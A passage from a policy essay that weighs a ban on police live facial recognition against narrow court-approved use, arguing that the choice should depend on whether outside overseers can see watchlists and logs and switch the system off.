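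Supporters of a ban reply that all these controls need the operator's cooperation. An operator could search for people who are not on the list a court approved. Better accuracy doesn't remove this risk, because a more accurate system is also better at finding a journalist. One minister may install a camera network to find missing children, and a later government can use it to search for protesters. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, points out that EU states can go further than the Act and ban searches of recordings as well.

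A ban, like these legal duties, binds only an operator who obeys the law. A police force willing to deceive a court about its watchlist could run a banned system in secret. Legal use at least creates records, such as the population register's log that exposed the police queries in Buenos Aires.

Supporters of a ban can reasonably argue that it is easier to check. When some searches are legal, outside observers need the operator's records to distinguish a lawful search from an unlawful one. Under a ban, a contract or a training course for live recognition is already evidence of a violation. This argument is weaker if police may still search recordings, because they can then buy the same software legally and run it on live video.

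The choice between a ban and narrow use should depend on whether someone outside the police can obtain the actual watchlist and log and switch the system off. Where a court or regulator really has that power, narrow use with prior approval seems defensible. Where nobody does, better security only protects the operator's control of the system, and a ban that includes searches of recordings is safer. Legislators can write this condition into the law, so that police can't use the cameras to search for anyone until the overseers have access, and must stop if the overseers lose it.
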